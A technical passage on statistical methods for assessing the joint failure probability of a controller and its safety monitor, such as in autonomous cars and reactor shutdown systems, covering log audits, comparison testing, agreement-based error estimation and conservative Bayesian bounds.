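Developers can easily lose the data from uneventful demands. Aslam and colleagues, for example, made recordings only when an alarm triggered them, so a reviewer can't check the quiet periods. A developer can solve this problem by also saving full data from a random sample of all demands, with or without an alarm.

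Salako and Muhammad cite a large American field trial of connected cars that recorded vehicle data ten times a second, along with synchronised video. Analysts later added details such as the weather, lighting and road geometry.

If a monitor makes ten decisions a second and an obstacle is in view for three seconds, the log gains 30 entries from one demand. An assessor who treats them as 30 independent successes will overstate the evidence. Salako and Muhammad count each decision separately but acknowledge that successive decisions may depend on one another.

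A log must also record whether each monitor failure was a miss or a false alarm. Salako and Muhammad consider a monitor that fails once after almost a trillion correct decisions. In their model, an assessor who knows which kind of failure occurred needs about ten trillion further correct decisions to regain 95% confidence in the monitor, while one who knows only that it failed would accept about a thousandth as many. Without that detail, the second assessor is too optimistic, even though the statistical method was designed to be conservative.

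### A million demands and a thousand alarms

Suppose that a car completes a million demands and its monitor raises 1,000 alarms. Engineers examine every alarm and find that 900 were right and 100 were false. Nobody examines the other 999,000 demands, on which the monitor accepted what the controller did. Two very different systems could have produced this log:

| | One hidden miss | 500 hidden misses |
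|---|---|---|
| Caught failures | 900 | 900 |
| False alarms | 100 | 100 |
| Demands without an alarm | 999,000 | 999,000 |
| Controller failures in total | 901 | 1,400 |
| Coverage | 99.9% | 64% |
| Joint failure probability | 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁴ |

The monitor's coverage is the share of the controller's failures that it detects. It is easily confused with the 90% figure, which is the share of alarms that were right. The log omits the failures the monitor missed, so it is not enough to calculate either coverage or the controller's own pfd, which includes those failures.

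In *Assessing the Reliability of Diverse Fault-Tolerant Software-based Systems*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2002) compare two kinds of record for a plant's two-channel safety shutdown system, both better than a disagreement log. A "clear box" record contains each channel's result on every demand, while a "black box" record shows only whether the whole system failed. Both count joint failures. Littlewood and colleagues assume that an observer can tell whether each channel failed. This is reasonable in a test where the tester knows that a shutdown was due, but on the road somebody has to find out whether there was an obstacle.

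To distinguish the two systems in the table, reviewers have to audit agreements, the demands that raised no alarm. If there are 500 hidden misses, a randomly chosen agreement has about a 0.05% chance (p) of being a hidden miss. The 3/p rule for failure-free operating records applies here too, so if reviewers audit about 6,000 randomly chosen agreements and find no failures, the assessor can rule out the second system with 95% confidence.

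This would show only that coverage is probably better than 64%, not that it is 99.9%. To rule out coverage of 90% or less, which means 100 or more hidden misses, reviewers would need about 29,500 audits without finding a miss. For 99%, which means nine hidden misses, they would need about 283,000, more than a quarter of the whole record.

### Thresholds and blind spots

The number of disagreements also depends on where engineers set the alarm threshold. *Formal Verification of an Approach for Systematic False Positive Mitigation* (Mehmed, Steiner and Čaušević) describes a monitor that calculates the free space around a car and rejects any planned path that leaves it. The monitor is simpler than the primary, so it draws a coarser outline around each obstacle. A safe path close to a parked car can cross this outline and trigger an alarm, even though both components detected the parked car.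 A more tolerant threshold would remove such entries from the log, but it might also remove some where the path was too close. With the raw outputs, an assessor can recount the disagreements at several thresholds.

Mehmed and colleagues propose sending the monitor's free space to the primary, which then plans only within the space that both consider free. They prove that this prevents false alarms under certain assumptions, including that the parts of the system fail independently. They leave misses to other measures, such as design diversity. A car built this way would log fewer disagreements even though neither component had become better at detecting obstacles.

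Reviewers can have the same blind spots as the components. If fog hides a pedestrian from the camera and the lidar, a reviewer who looks at the same data may see an empty road and record a joint failure as a correct decision. If reviewers recognise only half of all misses, 6,000 audits with no miss found would rule out only 1,000 or more hidden misses, instead of 500 or more, and the coverage could be as low as 47%. If the reviewers overlook exactly the obstacles that both components overlook, no number of audits will reveal them. A neural network used as a reviewer has the same problem, especially if it was trained on the same data as the primary.

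### How to audit a log

The following procedure turns a disagreement log into checked records, for which other evidence has established which component was right:

1. **Write the rules first.** Define a demand, a dangerous failure and a timely alarm before looking at the data. In Salako and Muhammad's example, the monitor should intervene only if continuing with the primary's plan would violate a stated safety condition.
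2. **Find independent ground truth.** Use evidence that neither component had at the time, such as another sensor or later observations. An object that is invisible at 80 metres may be obvious at ten. Hide both outputs from the reviewers, and include some records with known answers to measure how often the reviewers are wrong.
3. **Replay the alarms with and without the monitor.** This separates caught failures from false alarms and shows whether braking came in time.
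4. **Audit a random sample of agreements.** The size of the sample determines the coverage that the developer can claim.
5. **Audit difficult conditions more heavily.** Record the share of demands checked in each condition.
6. **Compare the results with outcomes.** Look for collisions and near misses that have no matching alarm.

*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) offers three measures for step 3. Safety gain compares the monitored system with the same system using a monitor that never raises an alarm. Residual hazard compares the monitored system with one whose primary component makes no errors. Availability cost is the performance lost because of the monitor. If every failure in the million-demand example is equally harmful, the safety gain is 900 prevented failures in both cases, but the residual hazard is 1 failure in one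 case and 500 in the other. The measures can also weight errors by harm, since overlooking a pedestrian on the pavement may be harmless.

Targeted audits can find joint failures much faster than random ones. In the earlier fog example, 100 of the 101 joint failures happened in fog, which was present on only 1% of demands. Auditing about 300 agreements logged in fog would very probably reveal at least one joint failure, whereas a random sample from all weather would need about 30,000 agreements to give the same chance.

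However, reviewers learn little about clear weather from the fog audits. If they check 1,000 clear-weather agreements and find no miss, there could still be almost 3,000 misses among the 990,000 clear-weather demands. To combine the samples, the assessor has to weight each finding. If reviewers check one in ten foggy agreements and one in a thousand clear ones, each miss they find in fog represents about ten misses, and each one they find in clear weather represents about a thousand.

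Outcome data can sometimes replace a large audit. If at least 0.6% of misses lead to a collision or near miss that the developer would hear about, 500 misses would have a 95% chance of producing at least one such event. A million demands without such an event would therefore rule out 500 misses about as strongly as 6,000 audits do. However, the developer needs evidence for the 0.6%, and the argument doesn't work for test drives on which a safety driver prevents the collisions.

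### Comparison testing and the PODS project

Software engineers have long used disagreement to find faults. In comparison testing, also called back-to-back testing, they run several programs written for the same task on the same inputs and investigate every difference in their outputs. The method is attractive because they don't have to work out the correct answers in advance.

In *PODS*, Bishop, Esp and colleagues (1986) compared three programs that shut down a nuclear reactor when its power is too high. Teams in England, Norway and Finland had written and tested the programs separately. According to Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, all the faults that the comparison revealed came from omissions and ambiguities in the requirements specification. Five of these faults were each in only one program, but two were each in two programs. A comparison of only the two programs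 that shared a fault could have missed it if both gave the same wrong answer.

Specification faults can make up a larger share of the faults that remain after ordinary testing. In another reactor experiment that Bishop reviews, they were 12 of the 104 faults found, but 10 of the 18 that remained after acceptance testing. In a twenty-program experiment described in *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability*, most of the shared faults were trivial and easy to detect, but the two difficult ones both came from ambiguities in the specification.

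When the PODS researchers repeated their comparison on early versions of the programs, they found 31 of 33 faults. They also found a common fault in the final programs, which they had thought were perfect. An incorrect acceptance test had caused it. A reviewer's mistake can similarly make a joint failure look like a correct decision.

Comparison testing did less well in two other experiments, where it found 18 of 27 faults and 123 of 270. Bishop suggests that different procedures may explain part of the difference. The PODS researchers examined all three programs after any discrepancy, whereas the other experiments counted a fault as found only if a majority vote identified it. Two wrong programs can outvote a correct one, so engineers who investigate a disagreement in a car should examine both components rather than assume that the monitor is right.

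Ron and colleagues used AI agents to generate programs in different languages. In 81 of 146 pairs of faulty programs that differed in language, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. If their wrong outputs also matched, comparing the two programs would not detect any of these failures.

*The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* (Popov and Littlewood, 2004) examines the worst case, in which programs that fail together always give the same wrong answer. In that case, comparison testing makes each program more reliable but not the pair. In the million-demand example, engineers might correct all 900 caught failures and none of the 500 misses. The log would then show no further justified alarms, which looks like success, but joint failures would be as frequent as before and coverage would have fallen from 64% to zero.

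Comparing only final outputs can also hide errors inside the components. Bishop describes a reactor program that triggers a shutdown if any one of several conditions is true. If one condition is already true, an error in another doesn't change the output. Errors in two programs therefore become visible on the same demands, those where all the other conditions are false. Even if the errors inside the programs are independent, the visible failures coincide about 1/P₀ times as often as they would if those failures were independent too, where P₀ is the probability that a fault-free program would not trigger a shutdown. If P₀ is 1%, they coincide about 100 times as often.

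Similarly, when a car waits at a red light, both components may overlook a pedestrian in front of it, but neither error has any effect because the car is stationary. Logging intermediate results, such as the list of detected objects, would give engineers a chance to notice that one component had overlooked the pedestrian.

### Estimating error rates from agreement alone

Checking records is expensive, so researchers have tried to estimate error rates without it. Dawid and Skene published the classic method in 1979, for situations such as several doctors assessing the same patients when nobody knows the correct answers. *Evaluating Classifiers Without Expert Labels* (2012) describes a version for classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories. The method starts with a guess at the correct answers, such as the answer most classifiers gave for each input, and estimates each classifier's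 error rates as if that guess were right. It then uses these rates to improve the guess and repeats the two steps until the results stop changing.

The method assumes conditional independence. *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (2013) defines this as follows for two classifiers A and B and a true answer Y:

P(A's answer and B's answer | Y) = P(A's answer | Y) × P(B's answer | Y).

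This means that, once the true answer is fixed, an error by A does not change the chance of an error by B. The paper suggests that this may be nearly true of advisers who did not communicate, or of algorithms with different design principles or sources of information. That suggestion relies on inferring failure independence from development independence, which Knight and Leveson's experiment showed to be unsafe.

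*Constrained Labeling for Weakly Supervised Learning* (2020) credits Platanios, Blum and Mitchell (2014) with the first method that works from agreement rates. Two classifiers that answer yes or no agree when both are right or both are wrong. If eA and eB are their error rates and eAB is the probability that both are wrong, then

agreement rate = 1 − eA − eB + 2eAB.

The agreement rate of two binary classifiers gives one equation with three unknowns: the error rate of each classifier and the rate at which both are wrong. A high agreement rate can mean that both are usually right or that they often make the same mistakes. *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles* (2021) gives an example with four inputs, in which two models are each wrong on two inputs and both are wrong on one. They agree half the time, which happens to match the accuracy of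 each. If both were wrong on the same two inputs, they would always agree but still be right only half the time.

Adding classifiers doesn't remove the difficulty. *Agreement Rate Initialized Maximum Likelihood Estimator for Ensemble Classifier Aggregation* (2018) explains that m classifiers have 2ᵐ − 1 individual and joint error rates, or 8,191 for 13 classifiers. There are more unknowns than equations, so Platanios and colleagues add constraints, such as choosing the solution with the least dependence between classifiers. An assessor cannot use that solution as evidence of independence, because the method selects the least dependent explanation of the data. The 2018 paper assumes independence to reduce the 8,191 unknowns to 13.

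With this assumption, three classifiers are enough. The joint error rate eAB becomes eA × eB, and the equation simplifies to

(1 − 2eA)(1 − 2eB) = 2 × agreement rate − 1.

Suppose that each pair of three obstacle detectors agrees on 82% of demands. The three equations then give each detector an error rate of 10%, so each pair should be wrong together on 1% of demands. But the agreement rates would be the same if each detector were wrong on 15% of demands and each pair were wrong together on 6%. In that case, the method would underestimate joint errors by a factor of six.

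Two other papers, *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (2023) and *The logic of NTQR evaluations of noisy AI agents* (2023), argue that Platanios and colleagues were wrong to multiply overall error rates for independent classifiers, because a classifier's error rate can depend on the true answer. Suppose an obstacle is present on 10% of demands, and two detectors each miss 10% of obstacles but never report one that isn't there. Each is wrong on 1% of all demands, so multiplication predicts that both are wrong on 0.01%. If they miss obstacles independently, the correct figure is 0.1%, ten times higher. Multiplication is valid if errors are independent over all demands, but independence given the true answer does not guarantee that.

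Agreement data can sometimes refute independence. *Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners* (2020) proposes a test with four classifiers, which form four groups of three. Each group yields an estimate of its members' error rates, and if the estimates for the same classifier differ, the classifiers' errors are probably not independent. In the paper's experiments, the estimates were consistent when the correlations between errors were small and inconsistent when they were large.

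Passing this test does not prove independence. If four detectors have the same error rates and share their errors equally, every group of three produces the same data and so the same wrong estimate. A car with one controller and one monitor has no groups of three to compare, so its developer must check records to learn how often both are wrong.

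## Estimating joint failures from checked records

Once reviewers have established whether each component was right on every demand, including those that raised no alarm, an assessor can count joint failures. The count has to support a claim about future demands. Even if the monitor has caught every controller failure so far, its chance of missing the next one may be well above zero, so the assessor needs an upper limit on that chance.

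### Counting misses among the controller's failures

Let m be the probability that the monitor misses a dangerous failure of the controller, which is 1 minus the coverage. If the controller has failed dangerously k times and the monitor has caught every failure, the usual rule for failure-free records gives 95% confidence that m is below 3/k.

Here k counts controller failures, and a good controller produces few of them. If it fails dangerously once in 10,000 hours, the evidence takes this long to collect:

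| Limit on the miss probability | Controller failures without a miss | Hours of driving | Time for 3,000 robotaxis at 20 hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 300,000 | 5 days |
| 1% | 300 | 3 million | 50 days |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 30 million | 500 days |

One miss raises the 3 in 3/k to about 4.7, which would extend the 500 days to about 790. Two misses raise the 3 to about 6.3.

With a miss probability below 10⁻³, the rate of joint failures is below 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. But the assessor could have reached the same limit without counting the controller's failures, because 30 million hours without a joint failure also give 3/30,000,000, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. In general, k failures in T hours give a joint failure rate below (k/T) × (3/k) = 3/T, which does not depend on k.

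Counting the controller's failures saves time only if some of them can be collected faster than in ordinary driving, such as on a test track where engineers stage situations that defeat the controller. The resulting coverage figure then applies only to the staged mix of situations. In the earlier fog example, the monitor misses 0.1% of the controller's failures in clear weather but 5.1% in operation, so clear-weather tests would underestimate the miss probability by a factor of about 50.

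The direct count works well when failures are frequent. In 100,000 demands, the car in the fog example would have about 199 controller failures, of which the monitor would miss about ten. The estimated miss probability is 5%, with a 95% upper limit of about 8%. The 95% upper limit on the joint failure probability is 1.7 × 10⁻⁴, not far above the true value of 1.0 × 10⁻⁴.

### Using each component's own failures

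A count of joint failures leaves out the tests in which only one component failed and what the assessor knew beforehand. In their 2002 study of a plant's two-channel shutdown system, Littlewood and colleagues asked whether this extra information would justify a stronger claim from the same number of tests. They compared the conclusions from a black box record, which shows only the joint failures, with those from a clear box record of both channels.

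Ordinary confidence levels can mislead when an assessor combines several kinds of evidence, which is a reason to use Bayesian methods instead. Suppose that channel A alone passes 100 tests and the complete system then passes 50. The confidence that the probability of failure on demand is below 10⁻³ is about 10% for channel A and 5% for the system, although the system can't be less reliable than one of its channels.

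On each demand, both channels fail with probability pAB, only A fails with probability pA − pAB, only B fails with probability pB − pAB, and otherwise both work. If these failures occur r₁, r₂ and r₃ times in n independent demands, the likelihood of the record is proportional to

pAB^r₁ × (pA − pAB)^r₂ × (pB − pAB)^r₃ × (1 − pA − pB + pAB)^(n − r₁ − r₂ − r₃).

The assessor also needs a prior, a probability distribution describing their beliefs about pA, pB and pAB before the test. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood and rescaling the result gives the posterior, which describes what they should believe after the test. Adding up the posterior over all values of pA and pB leaves a distribution for pAB, the probability of joint failure.

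Applying this to a controller and its monitor takes extra work, because driving on the road doesn't reveal whether the monitor would have caught a failure that the controller did not make. This problem doesn't arise with the two shutdown channels, because both respond to every demand. To count the demands on which only the monitor fails, engineers have to replay each demand with a dangerous command in place of the controller's and check whether the monitor raises an alarm in time.

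In their main example, Littlewood and colleagues assumed that long experience had established pA as 0.001 and pB as 0.0005. The joint failure probability then lies between 0 and 0.0005, and their simplest prior treats every value in this range as equally likely. They considered 10,000 demands with ten failures of A and five of B. The table shows the posterior, in units of 10⁻⁵, for different numbers of shared failures. The assessor is 95% sure that the joint failure probability is below the 95% limit.

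| Record | Median, joint failures only | Median, all failures | 95% limit, joint failures only | 95% limit, all failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 25.0 | 25.0 | 47.5 | 47.5 |
| No shared failure | 7.0 | 5.0 | 28.6 | 18.0 |
| One shared | 15.5 | 12.0 | 39.6 | 27.1 |
| Three shared | 30.0 | 28.3 | 46.5 | 41.3 |
| All five of B's shared | 37.5 | 44.0 | 48.0 | 48.5 |
| Neither channel ever fails | 7.0 | 42.0 | 28.6 | 48.5 |

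If the channels share no failures, the extra detail reduces the limit from 28.6 to 18.0. An assessor who counted only joint failures would need about 6,600 more demands without one to reach 18.0. If all five of B's failures are shared, the extra detail raises the estimate of joint failures. An assessor who ignored it would be too optimistic, so using less information is not always the cautious choice.

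Even the best result does not come close to demonstrating independence, because the limit of 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ is 360 times the product of the two pfds, 5 × 10⁻⁷.

### How the prior can waste or distort the evidence

Specifying a prior for three related probabilities is difficult, so statisticians often choose a mathematically convenient one. For four outcomes whose probabilities add up to 1, the usual choice is a Dirichlet distribution. Littlewood and colleagues found that with this prior, the clear box and black box methods always give the same answer for the joint failure probability.

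A Dirichlet prior works like a set of imaginary earlier tests. If it is equivalent to a₁ joint failures in a demands, the expected joint failure probability after the real test is

(a₁ + r₁) / (a + n).

This formula omits the separate failures r₂ and r₃, so an assessor who picks the prior for convenience gains nothing from recording them, however informative they are.

In the last row of the table, neither channel fails in 10,000 demands, yet the median estimate of the joint failure probability rises from 25.0 to 42.0. This happens because the calculation treats pA and pB as known, which fixes the average number of failures in 10,000 demands at ten for channel A and five for channel B. These failures affect 15 demands on average if the channels never fail together, but only ten if all of B's failures are shared. A run with no failures is about 150 times more likely in the second case, so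 it counts as evidence that failures overlap.

Littlewood and colleagues point out that a failure-free test is almost impossible if the pfds really are 0.001 and 0.0005. After such a test, a sensible assessor would conclude that the channels are better than expected, but the calculation can't be updated in this way because it treats the pfds as known. Littlewood and colleagues show that the estimate gets worse after a failure-free test of any length, so treating the pfds as known is useful only if the test is long enough to produce some failures.

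They also tried entering upper limits for the channel pfds as if they were the exact values. This is easier than specifying a full prior, and it gave more pessimistic results in all the typical cases they examined. In one of them, with 4,000 demands and one joint failure, the 95% limit was 0.00275 instead of 0.00076. They had no proof that the result is always pessimistic, and for records without failures it was too pessimistic to be useful.

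### What no shared failures can show

Littlewood and colleagues interpret the record with no shared failure as a sign of negative correlation, meaning that the channels tend to fail on different demands. They say that independence would lead one to expect 2.5 joint failures. This figure is wrong. If A fails on ten of 10,000 demands and B's failures are independent of A's, each of B's five failures has a one in 1,000 chance of coinciding with one of A's. The expected number is

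10 × 5 / 10,000 = 0.005.

The figure of 2.5 follows from the prior, whose mean joint failure probability of 0.00025 implies that half of B's failures are shared.

If A and B fail independently, the chance of seeing no joint failure in this record is 99.5%, so the result gives no reason to suspect negative correlation. It is evidence against strong positive dependence, because if half of B's failures coincided with failures of A, the chance of seeing no joint failure among the five would be 1 in 32. But if a tenth coincided, which is 100 times the rate under independence, the chance would still be 59%. The absence of joint failures would be reasonable evidence of negative correlation only after about six million demands, when we would expect three joint failures under independence.

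The 4,000-demand case contains a similar error. A fails 25 times and B fails 21 times, including one demand on which both fail. Littlewood and colleagues give the expected number of joint failures under independence as 1.4 and again see evidence of negative correlation. The correct figure is 25 × 21 / 4,000, or about 0.13. The one observed joint failure exceeds this, but the chance of at least one under independence is about 12%, so the evidence for positive dependence is weak.

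These errors affect only the interpretation, because the limits in the table come from the likelihood and the prior, which do not use the expected numbers. However, an assessor who copied the interpretation into a safety case would claim that diversity had done better than independence, which the record cannot show.

### Not worse than independence

A feasible test of a very reliable system may produce no failures. Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013), in *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system*, developed a method for this case after talking to engineers involved in licensing a two-channel protection system. The system needed a pfd no worse than 10⁻⁶, and the engineers multiplied claims of 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻² for the two channels. They considered these claims very pessimistic and expected the pessimism to make up for any modest dependence between the channels.

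Littlewood and Povyakalo objected that nobody had compared the size of the pessimism with that of the dependence. They ask the assessor for the probability d that the channels fail together more often than independence predicts. The remaining probability, 1 − d, is the assessor's confidence that failures are "not worse than independent". This is easier to defend than confidence in exact independence, because exact independence is a single point on a continuous scale.

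Before any joint testing, the worst case consistent with this belief is

pAB ≤ (1 − d) × pA × pB + d × min(pA, pB).

The second term assumes that if the favourable belief is wrong, every failure of the more reliable channel is shared. If both channels have a pfd of 10⁻³ and d is 10%, the bound is about 10⁻⁴, and almost all of it comes from the second term.

Failure-free tests of the whole system reduce the bound, because a system whose channels always failed together would probably have failed during the tests. After 2,000 demands without a system failure, the bound is 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ and the doubt has fallen to 3.7%. The worst remaining possibility is a joint failure probability of about 5 × 10⁻⁴, which is high enough to matter but low enough that such a system would pass all 2,000 tests fairly often.

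A regulator can also run the calculation backwards, which Littlewood and Povyakalo consider its most plausible use. The regulator starts with the developer's claim, test results and channel pfds, and calculates how small the doubt has to be. For a claim of 10⁻⁶, the largest acceptable initial doubts are as follows:

| Failure-free demands | Channel pfds of 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁴ | Both channel pfds 10⁻⁴ |
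|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| 50,000 | 11.3% | 12.4% |
| 100,000 | 21.1% | 22.9% |

Moving from the middle column to the last one makes the product of the pfds ten times smaller but hardly changes the acceptable doubt. Longer testing changes it much more. The engineers were therefore mostly wrong to hope that pessimistic channel figures would compensate for dependence. If their figures of 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻² were exact, the product would equal the claim and the acceptable doubt would be zero.

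A test of 100,000 demands is large but perhaps feasible, since Littlewood and Povyakalo cite plans for 50,000 test cases for a proposed British reactor. Showing a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ per demand with 95% confidence from system tests alone would take about three million demands.

The saving comes from the assessor's belief about dependence, for which there is very little evidence. Littlewood and Povyakalo know of no published data from real multi-channel systems, because operators do not routinely record when one channel fails and another saves the system. Their single data point comes from Knight and Leveson's experiment, where a statistical test failed to reject "not worse than independent" for 139 of 162 pairs of programs. They take the other 23 pairs, or 14%, as an estimate of the doubt about this hypothesis. The estimate may be too low, because a test can easily miss dependence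 between programs that rarely fail.

The fog example shows how the bound can become too low if the belief is wrong. Suppose an assessor knows that the controller and the monitor each have a pfd of 0.00199, and is 90% confident that they fail together no more often than they would if independent. The initial bound is 2.0 × 10⁻⁴, which is above the true joint failure probability of 1.0 × 10⁻⁴. The car then has a 36% chance of completing 10,000 demands without a joint failure. If it does, the bound falls to 7.9 × 10⁻⁶, about 13 times too low. The arithmetic is correct, but the assessor was 90% confident in a false belief, and 10,000 demands were too few to expose the mistake.

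The method also assumes that the assessor knows the channel pfds, and it does not update them during the system test. It does not cover tests with a joint failure. Littlewood and Povyakalo suggest extending it to use single-channel failures, since a record in which the channels each fail several times but never together should increase confidence in the pair.

### Stating only the beliefs that evidence supports

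The bound above is a special case of conservative Bayesian inference. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, trace the general idea to work published in 2011. The assessor states a few beliefs, such as 90% confidence that the pfd is below 10⁻³, instead of specifying a complete prior. Infinitely many priors fit these beliefs, so the assessor uses the one that leads to the most pessimistic conclusion after the test and claims no more than that conclusion.

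Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, solved a general version of the problem. The assessor divides the possible values of the probability of failure on demand (pfd) into ranges and gives each range a probability. The solution is the lowest justifiable probability that the software will handle its next m demands without failure. The worst-case prior puts all of each range's probability at a single value, often at one end of the range.

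In one example, the developer must show a 99% probability of passing the next 46 demands. Salako and Muhammad compare a complete prior, which treats all probabilities of failure on demand (pfds) from 0 to 1 as equally likely, with a partial prior, in which the assessor gives only the matching probabilities for three pfd ranges: below 10⁻⁶, from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴, and above 10⁻⁴.

| Failures in the test | Demands needed, complete prior | Demands needed, three ranges |
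|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 46,861 |
| 1 | 9,229 | 52,320 |
| 2 | 13,855 | 75,760 |
| 9 | 46,239 | 245,460 |

Both assessors assign the same probability to each range. The complete prior also specifies how the probability is spread within each range, and this assumption reduces the number of demands needed by about 42,000 if no failure occurs. An assessor who cannot justify the assumption should not accept the smaller number.

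An assessor can apply the same calculation to coverage by treating each controller failure as a demand on the monitor. If the controller fails once every 10,000 hours, the robotaxi fleet would need about 21 years to accumulate 46,861 failures, compared with about two years under the complete prior. The method is therefore practical for a reliable controller only if the assessor starts with much stronger evidence about the monitor than these three ranges represent.

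Sometimes no amount of testing can raise the guaranteed probability of future success above zero. Suppose the assessor has specified only two ranges for the pfd, above and below 10⁻³, and the software fails once. The worst-case prior puts all the probability of the lower range at a pfd of exactly zero, which the failure has ruled out. Only the upper range remains, and the stated beliefs allow the pfd to be close to 1, so the guarantee stays at zero however many successes follow.

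To avoid this result, the assessor needs a middle range that excludes perfection but still contains only low pfds. For the claim about 46 demands, the top of that range must be at most about 2.2 × 10⁻⁴. An ordinary statement such as "90% confident that the pfd is below 10⁻³" does not meet this condition, so the assessor should check that the condition is met before paying for the test.

### Correlated demands

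All the calculations so far assume that the result of one demand does not affect the chances of failure on the next. This differs from failure independence, which concerns two components on the same demand. Driving can easily violate both assumptions. A car that enters a fog bank may have several joint failures in a row, and a car on a clear motorway may have a long run of successes that provides little evidence of how it would perform in fog.

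Salako and Zhao model dependence between successive results. In their model, the system fails with overall probability x, but with probability λ immediately after a failure. Results are independent if λ equals x and positively correlated if λ is larger. The assessor supplies a probability that the results are positively correlated, along with the usual beliefs about the pfd.

In one of their examples, the assessor starts with 75% confidence that the pfd is no worse than 10⁻⁵ and wants to show that it is below 10⁻⁴. If the assessor also gives positive correlation a probability of 1%, their solution leads to these levels of guaranteed confidence:

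| Failure-free demands | Confidence that the pfd is below 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 87% |
| 100,000 | 96.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.3% |

As failure-free demands accumulate, confidence first rises and then collapses. Even a system with a pfd of 10⁻⁵ would have about a 1 in 22,000 chance of passing a million independent demands. If the demands are perfectly correlated, a system with a pfd slightly above 10⁻⁴ passes the first with a probability of about 0.9999, and if it does, it passes all the others. This worst-case explanation therefore becomes the more likely one, despite its small initial probability.

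Salako and Zhao connect this explanation to two practical problems, although it may seem artificial. The test generator might never produce the difficult inputs, or the procedure for judging results might overlook failures, much like the hidden misses in an unchecked log. More tests of the same kind cannot rule out either problem, so the assessor needs separate evidence that the demands are representative and that the reviewers recognise failures.

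The confidence does not collapse if the system might be perfect, because perfection would also explain an endless run of successes. But it still has an upper limit, which is 87.5% given 70% initial confidence in perfection and a 10% probability of positive correlation. This exception could help with a simple monitor that might be perfect, but not with a lidar monitor that is known to miss obstacles.

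The size of the effect depends strongly on how much the assessor doubts that test results are independent. In another example, a system that cannot be perfect passes 100,000 tests. Assuming independent results, the assessor can be 99% confident that its pfd is below 4.7 × 10⁻⁵. If the assessor instead assigns a 0.35% probability to positive correlation, the limit rises to 0.1, about 2,000 times higher. Few assessors could say whether their doubt was 0.35% or 0.1%, so a single reported limit is hard to trust. Reporting limits for several levels of doubt would be more honest.

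A few failures can eventually help the assessor gain confidence, because perfectly correlated results would be all failures or all successes. Confidence can approach 100% after enough further successes, but each failure makes the necessary test much longer, and consecutive failures make it longer still. If the assessor's initial confidence in the system is too weak relative to the doubt about correlation, confidence is zero after a failure and stays there.

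### Missing detail and the limits of the guarantee

An estimate is conservative only relative to the evidence and statistical model the assessor uses. This is why, in Salako and Muhammad's 2026 study of monitor records, the assessor who did not know whether a failure was a miss or a false alarm was too optimistic. When no failures occur, lacking this detail does not change the amount of testing required.

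If the assessor's beliefs allow that a good monitor might never make one of the two kinds of error, a single failure of either kind reduces the guaranteed confidence to zero, and no number of later successes can restore it. The assessor can avoid this by justifying a small minimum probability for each kind of error, for example from the error rates of similar monitors. In Salako and Muhammad's example, a minimum of 10⁻¹⁵ makes recovery possible, but only after an enormous number of further successes.

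If the record does not show which kind of failure occurred, they recommend calculating the confidence for every possibility and using the lowest. For example, two failures of unknown kind could be two misses, two false alarms or one of each. The same precaution would suit a record that gives the total failures of a controller and its monitor but not how many they shared. The assessor would calculate the confidence for every possible overlap, including the one in which all the monitor's failures were joint failures.

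Their model also assumes that the reviewers classified every decision correctly. Mistaking one joint failure for a success can change the result more than thousands of additional demands would, especially in methods that depend on a failure-free record.

### Choosing a method

The right method depends mainly on how often the components fail and on what the assessor can justify before the test.

| Method | Necessary inputs | When the result is usable |
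|---|---|---|
| Misses among controller failures | Checked controller failures from the intended conditions of use | The controller fails often enough, for example 300 times without a miss for a limit of 1% |
| Joint failures only | Number of demands and of joint failures | The claim is no stricter than about 3 divided by the number of demands |
| Each component's failures | All four outcomes and a prior for both pfds and their overlap | Both components fail several times, and the prior is neither a Dirichlet distribution nor a guess |
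| Not worse than independence | Both pfds, the doubt about dependence and a test without joint failures | The evidence for low dependence is strong and the test runs to tens of thousands of demands |
| Conservative Bayesian inference | Probabilities for a few ranges of the pfd, and the test record | The initial evidence is strong and at least one range lies below the target |
| The same, with correlated demands | Also the probability of positive correlation | That probability is very small, or separate evidence rules out the likely causes |

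The direct count is the best choice for a car whose controller fails every few hundred demands, because it requires no beliefs about dependence and an outside reviewer can repeat it. A reactor protection system may never fail during a feasible test, so its assessor has to use a method that starts from prior beliefs. The assessor should publish those beliefs with the result and show how much the limit changes under someone else's beliefs.

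## Evidence for learned components

A count of joint failures means the same for a neural network as for a hand-written program. But an assessor has less other evidence about a network, because developers use machine learning for tasks they cannot fully specify, such as recognising pedestrians.

If only the primary component is learned, engineers can still verify the monitor's rule, and the main difficulty is finding out when the primary fails. If only the monitor is learned, it will almost certainly miss some failures, so the assessor needs a measured miss rate. If both are learned, their training adds common causes of failure that an analysis of wiring and processors would not reveal.

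Two networks may learn from the same recordings, in which people in wheelchairs hardly ever appear. The same staff may have labelled the training images with the correct answers, following the same unclear instructions about half-hidden cyclists. Both networks may start from the same pretrained weights, the settings of a network already trained on a general task. If both teams train with the same simulator, both networks learn what rain looks like from that simulator.

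Labels can carry a blind spot from one sensor to another. According to Ferreira and colleagues, companies label stored recordings by hand, with the help of other sensors, or with other models. If a developer labels camera images automatically from lidar data, an object that reflects too little laser light gets no label, so the camera network learns to treat such objects as background. The camera-based controller and the lidar monitor then overlook the same objects.

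### Building a joint error table

The basic evidence is a table of joint errors on held-out data, which neither team used for training or tuning. The following invented example covers 20,000 encounters with pedestrians, split by condition:

| Condition | Encounters | Primary misses | Monitor misses | Both miss | Expected if independent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 15,000 | 150 | 300 | 30 | 3 | 10 |
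| Night, dry | 4,000 | 200 | 240 | 60 | 12 | 5 |
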